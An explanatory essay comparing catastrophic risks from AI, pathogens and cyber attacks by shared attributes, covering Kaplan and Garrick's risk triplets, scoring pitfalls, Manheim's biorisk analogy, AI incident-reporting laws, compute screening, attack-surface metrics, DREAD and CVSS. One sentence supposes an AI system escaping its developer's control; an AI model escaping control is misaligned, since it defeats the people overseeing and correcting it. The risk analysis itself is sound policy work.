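# Comparing catastrophic risks from AI, pathogens and cyber attacks on shared attributes

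## What it means to compare risks on several attributes

Comparing risks on several attributes means describing each risk with the same short list of properties, such as how many people it could kill, how fast it spreads and how hard the damage would be to repair. Decision analysts use this method to choose between houses, road schemes or candidate drugs. Analysts of catastrophic risk apply it to pandemics, cyber attacks and out-of-control AI systems, hoping to make these very different dangers comparable.

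With AI, pathogens and cyber attacks, a small group or a single mistake can start damage that spreads through the copying of genomes or code. Medicine and computer security have decades of experience with that kind of spread, and people who work on AI have looked to those fields for measures they could use.

### Hazard, threat and risk

OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) separates natural hazards, such as hurricanes, from human-caused ones, which include both failures of technology and deliberate attacks. "Threat" is a looser word. FEMA takes its definition from a 2010 Department of Homeland Security lexicon, which covers any occurrence, person, entity or action with the potential to do harm, so a hurricane is both a threat and a hazard. In computer security, "threat" usually means an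 attacker or the thing an attacker uses.

Risk, unlike hazard, includes the likelihood of harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean as an example of a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, while crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one. Kaplan and Garrick write this as risk = hazard / safeguards, so more safeguards shrink a risk but never bring it to zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it.

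Their formal definition starts from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form triplets of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(s1, p1, x1), (s2, p2, x2), ..., (sN, pN, xN)}

Take out the probabilities and what remains is the hazard.

Each scenario on such a list is a category. "Pipe break" in a reactor study covers breaks of many sizes, and "pandemic" covers a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident and a deliberate release, which differ in likelihood and in what would prevent them. "AI incident" is looser still, since it covers both a system that fails by itself and a person who uses a working system to do harm. An analyst who gives "pandemics" and "AI" one score each has already chosen what each category includes, and a different choice could change the scores.

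Many people define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths equals the certain loss of a thousand lives. They preferred to keep the whole curve, which gives the probability of damage at or above each level. An accident can also cause several kinds of damage at once. For a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, they give a table of the probability that at least N people receive a radiation dose of at least D. The probability is about 1 in 85,000 for one person and the smallest dose in the table. The table treats the number of people and the size of the dose as separate attributes of the same accident.

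Nobody can count the frequency of catastrophes that have never happened, so Kaplan and Garrick treated probability as a degree of belief. By their definition, giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. They also addressed a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear power, that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They responded by adding one entry to the list for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, and giving that entry a probability too. This is reasonable within one domain, but it makes comparisons between domains harder. Epidemics have a long record and AI systems a short one, so the extra entry may account for a much larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from epidemics.

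### Attributes, profiles and scales

An attribute is a property on which every risk in the comparison gets a value. It may be part of the triplet itself, like probability or number of deaths, or a reason why one of those is high. Attack surface, for instance, is the set of points through which a threat can reach and harm what someone is protecting. Adaptability is how fast and how far a threat changes in response to a defence. Ease of proliferation has two easily confused senses. It can mean how readily the harmful thing itself spreads, as a virus does from person to person, or how readily people can pass on the ability to make it, as they would a recipe.

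A risk's profile is the set of its values on all the attributes, before anyone adds them up. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, shows the profiles of five houses in a table, with a row for each house and columns for price, location, character and floor area. Some entries are numbers and others are yes or no.

How the entries can be used depends on their scale. Deaths and dollars are on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal units, so 200 deaths is twice as many as 100. "Low, medium, high" is an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Decision analysts often score options from 0 to 100 on an interval scale. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, warns that a score of 80 on such a scale does not mean a performance five times as good as a score of 16.

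Risk comparisons often use ordinal scales because better numbers are missing. Paté-Cornell (2025) contrasts quantitative risk analysis, which computes probabilities and consequences, with qualitative assessment, which generally yields adjectives such as "small". *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) begins with Kaplan and Garrick's triplets and pairs each biological attack with a version in which the attacker uses AI. Nobody has the data to fill in the probabilities, so the paper instead uses a notional table that grades each step of an attack low, medium or high for time, cost, knowledge and resources.

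Describing hazards with these grades does no harm, but replacing the grades with numbers and adding them up causes problems. Suppose hazard P is high on one attribute and low on another, while hazard Q is medium on both.

| Codes for low, medium, high | P (high, low) | Q (medium, medium) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | P |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | Q |

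The judgements about both hazards are the same in every row. Every row also puts low below medium and medium below high, which is all that the words mean. P ranks ahead when the step from medium to high is bigger than the step from low to medium, and Q ranks ahead when it is smaller. The tie in the top row depends on the assumption that the steps are equal, which the analyst may have made without noticing.

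The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew a general rule from such cases. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he argued that people should use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate coding. The rule has always had critics. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who build statistical software around Stevens's scale types ignore both the old criticisms and decades of newer work in data analysis. They may well be right about how statisticians should explore data, but their objection is little help with P and Q, where the order of the two hazards changes with the coding and somebody may have to act on that order.

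A better remedy is to ask how much each step on the scale matters. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes a fictional crisis service where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Analysts get these values by questioning the people whose preferences count. For P and Q, they would ask whether a move from medium to high is worse than a move from low to medium, and by how much.

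### The weighted sum and its condition

Aggregation is the rule that turns a profile into a single score or rank. The standard rule is the weighted sum:

V = w1v1 + w2v2 + ... + wnvn

Here v1 to vn are a risk's values on the n attributes, w1 to wn are the weights, usually fractions that add up to 1, and V is the overall score.

A weight is a number that sets how much one attribute counts relative to another. Morton compares weights to exchange rates between currencies. He thinks it is meaningless to ask in general whether saving lives is more important than saving money, but people can say how much they would pay for a safety feature that saves a stated number of lives. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's appraisal handbook, gives the example of a family buying a car. If all the cars on the list are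 about equally safe, safety should get a small weight because it barely separates them, even though it sounds like the most important attribute. Analysts therefore ask people to compare the swing from worst to best on each attribute. By the same reasoning, severity should get a large weight if the risks on a list range from a hundred deaths to a billion, but a small one if every risk would kill about a million people.

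Modest changes in the weights can reverse a result. In the same guidance, option A scores 100, 75, 75 and 100 on four criteria, and option C scores 80, 100, 40 and 30. Weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent put A ahead by 85 to 78.5, but weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent put C ahead by 83 to 82.5.

The weighted sum also works only if the importance of a step on one attribute does not depend on the level of another, whatever the weights. Decision analysts call this preferential independence. The test in *Multi-criteria analysis* is whether someone can score the options on one criterion without knowing how they score on the rest, and the Government Analysis Function tells practitioners to take notice when people answer "it depends". The manual's counterexample is the dessert trifle, because the pleasure of eating one is not the sum of its jelly, custard and sponge. Morton gives another from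 health economics. If the value of extra life were a weighted sum of its length and quality, an extension of zero length in perfect health would be worth something. Health economists multiply the years by a quality factor instead.

The same problem arises with severity and spread. Suppose one strain of a pathogen kills 1 per cent of the people it infects and another kills 2 per cent. If each strain infects 1,000 people, the second kills 10 more people than the first. If each infects a million, the second kills 10,000 more. No fixed number of points for the higher death rate can be right in both cases.

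An analyst can add infections and the fatality rate and still rank outbreaks correctly by deaths if both are on logarithmic scales. This works because deaths equal infections times the fatality rate, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But it requires ratio-scale numbers above zero. Codes of 1, 2 and 3 work only if each band is the same multiple of the one below.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* describes a more difficult interaction, in which an attacker spreads Salmonella at a salad bar. A more dangerous strain makes each illness worse, but it may be harder to obtain, and severe or unusual illness may also prompt a stronger public-health response, which reduces the harm. Greater severity could therefore conceivably lower the total damage where health services are alert, but would raise it where they are not. Severity would then have no fixed direction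 of effect, and taking logarithms would not help.

Dominance avoids weights. One risk dominates another if it is at least as bad on every attribute and worse on at least one. A hazard that is high on the first attribute and medium on the second dominates both P and Q, and it ranks as the worse risk under every coding that keeps the order and every set of positive weights. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, dominance is rare in practice. Adding attributes makes it rarer, because the otherwise milder risk may be worse on one of the new ones.

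### Describing, ranking and borrowing safeguards

People compare risks to describe them, to rank them, and to decide whether a safeguard that works in one domain will work in another.

The table of profiles is enough to describe the risks. Consumer magazines print such tables for electrical goods and leave each reader to decide what matters. Words and natural units work better than scores in this kind of table. *Multi-criteria analysis* advises against 0-to-100 scores when the attributes won't be weighted, because they give "the intuitive but incorrect message that the scores can then be added together".

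Ranking risks requires much more. Unless one risk dominates the others, the analyst needs scores whose steps have a known size, weights based on the swing from one end of each attribute's scale to the other, and attributes that pass the independence test. British guidance on public spending rules out "simple scoring and weighting", which skips these requirements. Risk matrices, which plot likelihood against impact, have related faults. Even a sound ranking is a poor guide to where money should go, because the worst risk may be one that nobody can do much about.

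An overall risk score can't show whether a safeguard against one hazard will work against another, because that depends on how the safeguard works. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* gives the example of companies that sell DNA by mail order, many of which screen orders to keep dangerous material from malicious buyers. Screening can work because the attacker in that scenario has to get something physical from a supplier who can refuse. Whether a hazard depends on such a supplier is itself an attribute, and for deciding whether screening will work against another hazard, it matters more than speed, severity or adaptability. Screening orders will do nothing about a hazard that needs no supplier, even if it matches the first hazard on those other attributes.

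## A 2024 comparison of biological risk and AI risk

People who write about AI policy often compare AI with dangerous pathogens. Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, argued that the differences between the two matter more than the similarities. His blog post is about 800 words long and has three headings: attack surface, mitigation and standards. Under each one he describes biological risk and then AI risk, without scoring either.

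Manheim uses "AI risk" to include harm to society from AI systems, careless or deliberate misuse, and AI agents that are dangerous in themselves. He excludes interactions between AI risk and biological risk.

### Attack surface, mitigation and standards

Manheim treats hosts' bodies as the attack surface for pathogens. Human bodies change little, scientists study them intensively, and evolution has had a very long time to give them defences. He calls the attack surface for AI nearly unlimited. It includes insecure computer systems, human bodies, courts, governments, infrastructure and the economy, and he doubts that many of these could withstand an attack.

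For pathogens, Manheim lists where the harm gets in, but for AI he also lists what the harm could reach afterwards. COVID-19 got in through people's airways, but it went on to disrupt courts, elections and supply chains. He also counts human bodies as part of AI's attack surface, although one obvious way for AI to harm them is by helping someone make a pathogen, an interaction he has set aside. He is probably still right that AI has more ways in, since a pathogen can't break into a bank's computers. But the gap is smaller than his lists suggest, and he has no unit for measuring it. Computer scientists can measure the attack surface of software, but their methods don't extend to a court system.

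On mitigation, Manheim described many partly effective defences against disease. Decades of work have made laboratory accidents rarer, and a treaty bans biological weapons. By his account, the only violations in recent decades were a few small, failed attempts. Earlier, however, the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing the treaty. Manheim found that defences against AI risks existed almost entirely in theory, and he thought the effect of the EU's AI Act was unclear.

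Manheim also compares budgets, putting global health spending at tens of trillions of dollars a year and spending on AI risk at a few tens of millions at most, a ratio of about a million to one. The health figure looks too high, since the world economy produces only a little over $100 trillion a year. It also covers all health care, while the AI figure covers only work on AI's dangers. Manheim includes the rest of health care because governments can redirect much of it to a pandemic, as they have before. That is a real advantage, but technology companies can also move engineers onto an urgent problem, and he doesn't count their budgets.

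The third heading, standards, covers rules for reporting and for safe work. Many countries make disease reporting mandatory, and the national and international bodies that receive the reports are well known. Laboratory safety rules largely work when people follow them, though people often ignore the weaker rules for agents whose danger is only suspected. Manheim wrote that in AI it was unclear what to report, there was nobody to report it to, and no standards governed the development of risky new systems. Many AI researchers opposed such rules and called the dangers absurd or theoretical.

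### Objections and replies

One commenter objected to the first heading because pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim replied that other hosts, much like humans, are static, well adapted and increasingly well understood. This argument is less convincing for crops than for people, because farmers plant huge fields of nearly identical plants, bred largely for yield, and a disease that can infect one plant can often infect the rest.

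Another commenter doubted that immunologists would call their own field well understood. The commenter imagined a company asking an immunologist whether a new vaccine, made from a piece of a virus's surface protein, would make the immune system attack the patient's own body, and expected the immunologist to laugh and tell the company to run laboratory tests and then trials. Manheim answered that immunologists at least have accepted, if expensive, methods for finding out, as well as computer models that help narrow the search. He cited one model that was right about 70 per cent of the time. In AI, he said, nobody can verify that a system is safe without deploying it.

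That last claim is too strong, because developers do test AI systems before release, although there are serious questions about how well the tests predict behaviour in use. Manheim's reply also changes the attribute from how well scientists understand the target to whether they can test a defence before relying on it. The second is more useful to someone choosing safeguards, because a doctor can use a vaccine that passed its trials without knowing every detail of how it works.

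The most fundamental objection came from a commenter named Steve, who thought the post treated similarity as a single quantity, as if one could add up the analogies, subtract the disanalogies and get a "General Factor of Analogizability". He asked whether he and Manheim were more alike than different. They are extremely similar if the topic is animal anatomy, but probably quite different if it is films or exercise routines, and without a topic the question has no answer. Likewise, a difference between pathogens and AI can undermine a particular claim based on the comparison, but it can't be "compelling" in general.

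Manheim agreed that ideal reasoners would keep the similarities and differences separate, but said that real people weren't doing so. He said that if people kept claiming that anyone who dislikes Steve will probably dislike David too, he would be comfortable calling Steve an unhelpful analogy for David. He offered two milder titles, including one that called biorisk "Misleading as a General Analogy for AI Risk", and Steve thought both were improvements.

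They disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. Manheim was happy for people to say that AI progress is exponential and that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against exponential growth. He strongly opposed the claim that "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". In line with Steve's point, a listener can check the first comparison because it specifies how AI and COVID-19 are alike, but has to guess which regulations the second refers to and why they would work.

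The remaining dispute is about how much harm careless analogies do. One commenter found a short comparison the fastest way to explain AI risk to a complete beginner. Manheim thought that people who address the public should stop using such shortcuts. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* gives him some support, since it holds that framings and analogies can strongly affect policy. But his evidence that this particular analogy misleads people is his own experience of the discussions, and he doesn't count cases.

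### A space with more dimensions

Another commenter proposed extending the post's comparison by placing these risks, along with computer security, in a "hand-designed multidimensional space of factors". Each of Manheim's headings would become an axis, along with others. An analyst could then ask where AI is closer to a computer worm than to a biological virus, which a comparison of only two domains can't show.

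The same commenter summed up the post as showing that AI risk is at least as bad as biological risk and in many ways much worse. This is close to a claim of dominance. The claim holds for Manheim's three headings because, in his account, AI has a larger attack surface, weaker mitigation and poorer standards.

But none of the three headings covers how likely a catastrophe is or how many people it would kill. Adding an attribute for deaths already caused would mean AI was no longer worse on every attribute, because pandemics have killed many millions of people and AI has no comparable record. Past deaths may be a bad guide to future ones, especially for a new technology. Still, an analyst who left them out would have to defend that choice, and the claim that AI is worse on every attribute would depend on it.

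### The threat and the response to it

Only attack surface describes the threat, while mitigation and standards describe what people have done about it so far. Kaplan and Garrick's formula divides hazard by safeguards, so attack surface belongs mostly in the numerator, and mitigation and standards belong in the denominator.

Someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is today needs both parts of the comparison, but someone deciding whether to copy a rule from biology has to treat missing institutions differently. Manheim observed that biology had bodies to receive reports and AI had none. This difference is real, and it is why people propose creating such a body for AI. A difference counts against the proposal only if it would stop the new body from working, for example if developers couldn't tell when an incident had happened.

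The threat and the response to it can't be completely separated. In discussing standards, Manheim says that researchers generally follow safety rules for pathogens because the rules protect the researchers themselves. This motive comes from the nature of the threat, since a careless technician may be the first to fall ill. An engineer who is careless with an AI system usually runs no such personal risk, and a legislature can't create that motive as easily as it can create a reporting office. Voluntary compliance may therefore be weaker in AI than in biology even where both have good rules.

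### AI reporting rules by late 2026

Governments changed AI's position on the standards axis within about two years of the post. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for such models adds detail. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains the new role of California's emergency office. *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026) gives the Illinois deadline and the two recipients of reports.

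| Jurisdiction | Who receives the reports | Usual deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | January 2027 |

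Many of the Illinois law's substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

New York's law settles most of the questions that Manheim said had no answer. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also submit reports.

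The new system is narrower than disease reporting. Doctors must report a notifiable disease whoever the patient is, while the New York law covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*), so an incident with a smaller model falls outside it. The oversight office is also very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September, just over three months before the law was due to take effect.

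Outsiders will learn less from the reports than epidemiologists learn from published case counts. California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws and will instead publish a yearly summary, or send one to lawmakers, with the details removed. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027 under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's follow from 2028. In late 2026, an analyst would have had no official American count of AI incidents to compare with the frequency of laboratory accidents.

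Manheim's statement about missing safety standards has held up better than the one about missing reporting bodies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for what developers disclose. It requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In New York, large developers write their own safety frameworks, which they must publish and face penalties for breaking. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits. These requirements are still far less specific than a laboratory manual that tells every worker how to handle a given pathogen.

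He also wrote that no international law banned the development or misuse of dangerous AI. State laws and an EU regulation don't change that. The American rules could also change again, so any score for AI on mitigation or standards needs a date. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a federal bill that, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. In November, one of its sponsors released a summary of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws.

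### From DNA orders to computing power

Steve's objection implies a test, which is to identify what makes a particular safeguard work in biology and check whether the same conditions hold for AI. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the logical form of an argument by analogy: B leads to conclusion C, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, so A also leads to C. Which similarities are relevant depends on the conclusion.

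Manheim's three headings don't settle whether the screening of mail-order DNA supports a rule that companies renting out large amounts of computing power, or "compute", should screen their customers. Attack surface concerns where harm arrives, but screening acts long before that. The absence of a rule in AI is the reason for asking the question, so it doesn't help answer it.

Dependence on a supplier is the attribute that most supports the analogy. If a high-end AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, it would take about 8,000 years to reach New York's threshold of 10^26. A developer would therefore need 8,000 such chips for a year, or 32,000 for three months. Few companies can rent out that many, and they would almost certainly notice the order, whereas a dangerous piece of DNA is small enough to fit in an envelope. However, some of the largest AI developers own data centres,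 so no rental company could refuse them, and the check would have to take place when chips are sold.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the supplier can learn from an order. A DNA company receives the sequence and can compare it with those of known pathogens. A compute company sees how many chips the customer wants, for how long and who is paying, but the same chips could train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Because the order reveals so little about how the chips will be used, the compute proposal refers to screening customers, whereas the DNA rule refers to screening orders.

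How well a check on buyers works also depends on who poses the danger. It might stop a terrorist group or a front company, but it would do little about a well-known AI company whose system escapes its control, because that company would pass the check. A supplier would have to ask such a company for something else, such as evidence of adequate safety testing. Similarly, DNA screening can't prevent an accident in a laboratory that ordered its material legitimately.

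Once a developer has trained a model, other people can run copies of it with far less compute than the training took. Someone who steals the model, or misuses one that is openly available, therefore never has to place a large order for compute. Pathogens can also be copied, because a person with a live sample can grow more of it. Both kinds of screening therefore have to work before the model or pathogen gets out. Protecting a model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned, addresses the theft that customer screening misses. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York requires large developers to explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

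The last attribute is how easily a buyer can get around the check. Someone could divide a DNA order among several companies, or a training run among several data centres, so suppliers in both domains may need to share information. A compute threshold has another weakness, because it measures the calculations used in training rather than the model's capability. If a better training method halves the calculations needed, a model that once took 1.2 × 10^26 will take 0.6 × 10^26 and fall below the threshold, though it is just as capable.

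The DNA case therefore supports screening large compute customers to stop an unknown or malicious group from training a powerful model on rented chips. It gives little support for screening as a defence against stolen models, misuse of existing models or accidents at established companies.

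## Attack surface and severity scores in computer security

Manheim took the term "attack surface" from computer security, where engineers have tried for more than twenty years to measure it. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced it informally for the Windows operating system. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing then compared versions of a system by counting the opportunities each gives an attacker. They deliberately left bugs out of the count. The number of known bugs depends partly on how hard people have looked, so a program nobody had examined would seem perfectly safe.

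Early measurements of attack surface used lists of opportunities for attack drawn up for particular operating systems. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues called those methods ad hoc in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (2007) and proposed one that other people could apply to other software.

### Counting the ways into a program

Their metric covers the methods, channels and untrusted data items that an attacker can use to send data into a program or get data out of it. Methods are pieces of the program's code that exchange data with the outside. Channels are the program's connections, such as the network port on which a mail server receives requests. Untrusted data items are stored data, mostly in files, that both the program and an outsider can use. For example, an attacker might plant something harmful in a settings file and wait for the program to read it.

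Each item contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, damage potential depends on privilege, which is what the operating system allows that piece of code to do. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must obtain first. The attack surface is a list of three sums:

attack surface = (Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data items)

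Manadhata and colleagues applied this to ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two FTP servers, which let people store and fetch files over a network. They gave 5 points of damage potential to code running as root, the all-powerful account on a Unix machine, 4 to code running under a special ProFTPD account, and 3 to code with an ordinary user's privileges. For effort, they gave 5 points where the attacker needs root access, 3 where a normal login is enough, and 1 where anyone can get in. A root-level method open to anyone therefore contributes 5/1 = 5, and the same method behind a login contributes 5/3, or about 1.7. Wu-FTPD had 39 root-level entry and exit points that needed no login, which contributed 195 of its 392.33 points for methods.

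| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

The first figure appears to be an error, since the paper's own counts give 322.00, but ProFTPD still scores lower. Manadhata and colleagues don't add the three columns together. ProFTPD has the smaller surface on methods and Wu-FTPD on data items, so neither server dominates, and an administrator has to decide which kind of attack worries them more. They also compared two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, and found dominance only on channels. Cyrus opens every channel that Courier opens and one more, so its channel surface is larger whatever points anyone assigns.

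The ranking on methods is much less stable. When Manadhata and colleagues put privilege levels 2 points apart and access levels 17 apart, Wu-FTPD had the larger surface, by 444.6 to 349.7. When they put privilege levels 17 apart and access levels 6 apart, ProFTPD had the larger one, by 1,785.3 to 1,672.1. In both runs, root was rated above the special account, and the special account above an ordinary user. But ProFTPD runs a lot of code under its special account, and with the wider privilege spacing that account was rated nearly seven times as dangerous as an ordinary user's, up from less than twice. This is the same ordinal-scale problem as with hazards P and Q, but in working software.

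They intend the points as ratios, so a level scored 6 should allow twice the damage of a level scored 3, but they set the ratios from their own knowledge of the programs. They advise users to choose medium-sized privilege steps so that both privilege and access rights affect the result, but this choice is not evidence of how much worse root access is. Their own FTP comparison used privilege steps of 1, which is below the range they recommend.

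To validate the method, they surveyed twenty expert system administrators and statistically analyzed two years of Microsoft's security bulletins. These checks concern the steps of the method, such as whether privilege is a sensible sign of damage, and give less support to the totals. Testing the totals would require measuring many programs and finding out whether attackers did more harm to the ones with larger attack surfaces.

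According to Manadhata and colleagues, a large attack surface means that attackers are likely to find any flaws in the code easier to use and more rewarding, not that the code has many flaws. They recommend the metric for comparing versions of one program or programs that do the same job. They undercounted entry points because they had no tool that could trace data as it passed from one method to another. The metric also leaves out side-channel attacks, in which someone learns secrets from things like a machine's timing or power use.

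### Why Microsoft gave up DREAD

A company with many security flaws has to decide which to fix first. Microsoft's early method for this was DREAD, named after its five attributes: damage, reproducibility (how reliably an attack works), exploitability (how little skill or work it takes), affected users and discoverability. *DREAD Threat Modeling*, a university course text, describes a version that scores each attribute from 0 to 10 and adds the scores. Other versions score from 1 to 10 and take the average.

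Averaging produced odd results with discoverability. Suppose a flaw scores 7 on the other four attributes and, on Monday, 1 for discoverability because nobody outside the company knows about it. Its average is 5.8. On Tuesday someone posts the details on a public mailing list, so discoverability rises to 10 and the average to 7.6. If the company fixes only flaws that score above 6.5, it would now fix this one, though the code is the same as on Monday.

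Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* describes how this happened repeatedly at Microsoft. Its engineers needed one system for flaws they found themselves and another for flaws that outsiders reported, and the two could give conflicting ratings. Nobody had defined the difference between a 6 and a 7 either, so raters gave different numbers, and with a cut-off at 6.5 their choice decided whether a flaw got fixed. Microsoft replaced DREAD with a "bug bar", written rules that assign a severity level to each kind of flaw. An engineer using a bug bar decides which description fits, which is easier to argue about than whether damage is 6 or 7.

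Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling (the search for design weaknesses) at Microsoft, complained in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that DREAD added numbers without defining their scales and so risked making an assessment "appear algorithmic when it's not". David LeBlanc, who had described DREAD with Howard in *Writing Secure Code*, largely agreed, and conceded on a Microsoft blog that they had developed it without academic rigour. In Microsoft's *DREAD and the PHB*, he wrote that risk depends on the flaw itself, whether somebody is trying to exploit it and what there is to gain, and that DREAD covers only the flaw. He still thought it a reasonable start for a technical discussion, but advised engineers to give their managers a paragraph of explanation instead of a score.

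### The CVSS formula

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard severity score for software flaws. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. Analysts use it to score entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Unlike DREAD, CVSS has raters choose from a few defined answers for each attribute, and the specification assigns a number to each answer.

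The base score in version 3.1 has two parts. Impact depends on how much an attacker can damage confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), that is, read secrets, alter data or stop the system working. Each takes the value 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0.56 for a high one. Exploitability depends on the attack vector (AV), which is how close the attacker has to get, the attack's complexity (AC), the privileges required (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI), such as open a file. For a flaw whose damage stays within the component under attack, the formula is:

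Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the damage can cross into other components, the impact formula changes and the sum is multiplied by 1.08.

A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone on the internet can exploit it easily, without a login or a user's help, to gain full control. C, I and A are all 0.56, so impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8 and falls in the "critical" band, which starts at 9.0.

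Each further kind of damage adds less to the score, so the formula isn't a plain weighted sum. If the same flaw only exposed secrets, it would score 7.5. Full damage to integrity as well would raise that to 9.1, and adding full damage to availability would raise it to 9.8. This makes sense because an attacker who can already read and rewrite everything gains relatively little by also being able to switch the machine off.

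Adding impact to exploitability is harder to defend. A flaw might allow total damage, but only to an attacker who is physically at the machine, already has administrator privileges, tricks a user into helping and depends on conditions outside their control. Its exploitability is only 0.12, yet it scores 6.0, while a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a limited amount of data scores 5.3. Multiplying impact by exploitability would instead rank the second flaw far higher. Security engineers may have good reasons to rate the first flaw higher, but the formula does so whether or not they have them.

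Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) that the formula had no formal or empirical justification. FIRST dropped the formula in version 4.0, published in November 2023. The designers of the new version sorted its roughly 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, so that the combinations in each group were roughly equal in severity. They asked experts to compare examples from different groups and used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts then chose the boundaries between ratings such as "medium" and "high", and the designers spread the groups within each rating across its range of scores. A small adjustment within each group means that changing a single answer can still change the score.

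In one group of answers, a flaw goes to the top level if an attacker can use it over the network with no privileges and no help from a user. It goes to the middle level if only one or two of those conditions hold and the attacker doesn't need to touch the machine, and to the bottom level otherwise. Experts can judge each combination as a whole, so they don't have to estimate how much a login requirement matters on its own. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of an internet-facing system now scores 9.3 if the damage doesn't spread to other systems.

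This is a better use of expert judgement than a formula with coefficients like 6.42 and 8.22. But the result is still a ranking with numbers attached, based on the opinions of the experts FIRST consulted.

### Severity used as risk

FIRST has long stated in its guidance that CVSS measures severity, not risk, but many organisations prioritise repairs by base score. Under payment-card rules, for instance, almost any flaw with a base score of 4.0 or more results in a failed external security scan.

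Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* points out that a queue sorted by CVSS score puts a 9.8 vulnerability that nobody ever exploits ahead of a 7.2 that attackers are already using. SANS Internet Storm Center makes the same point with a dormant 9.8 in obscure software and a 6.5 that ransomware gangs use as one step in their attacks. In terms of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, the CVSS base score describes the consequence and how easy the attack would be, but not the probability that anyone will attempt it.

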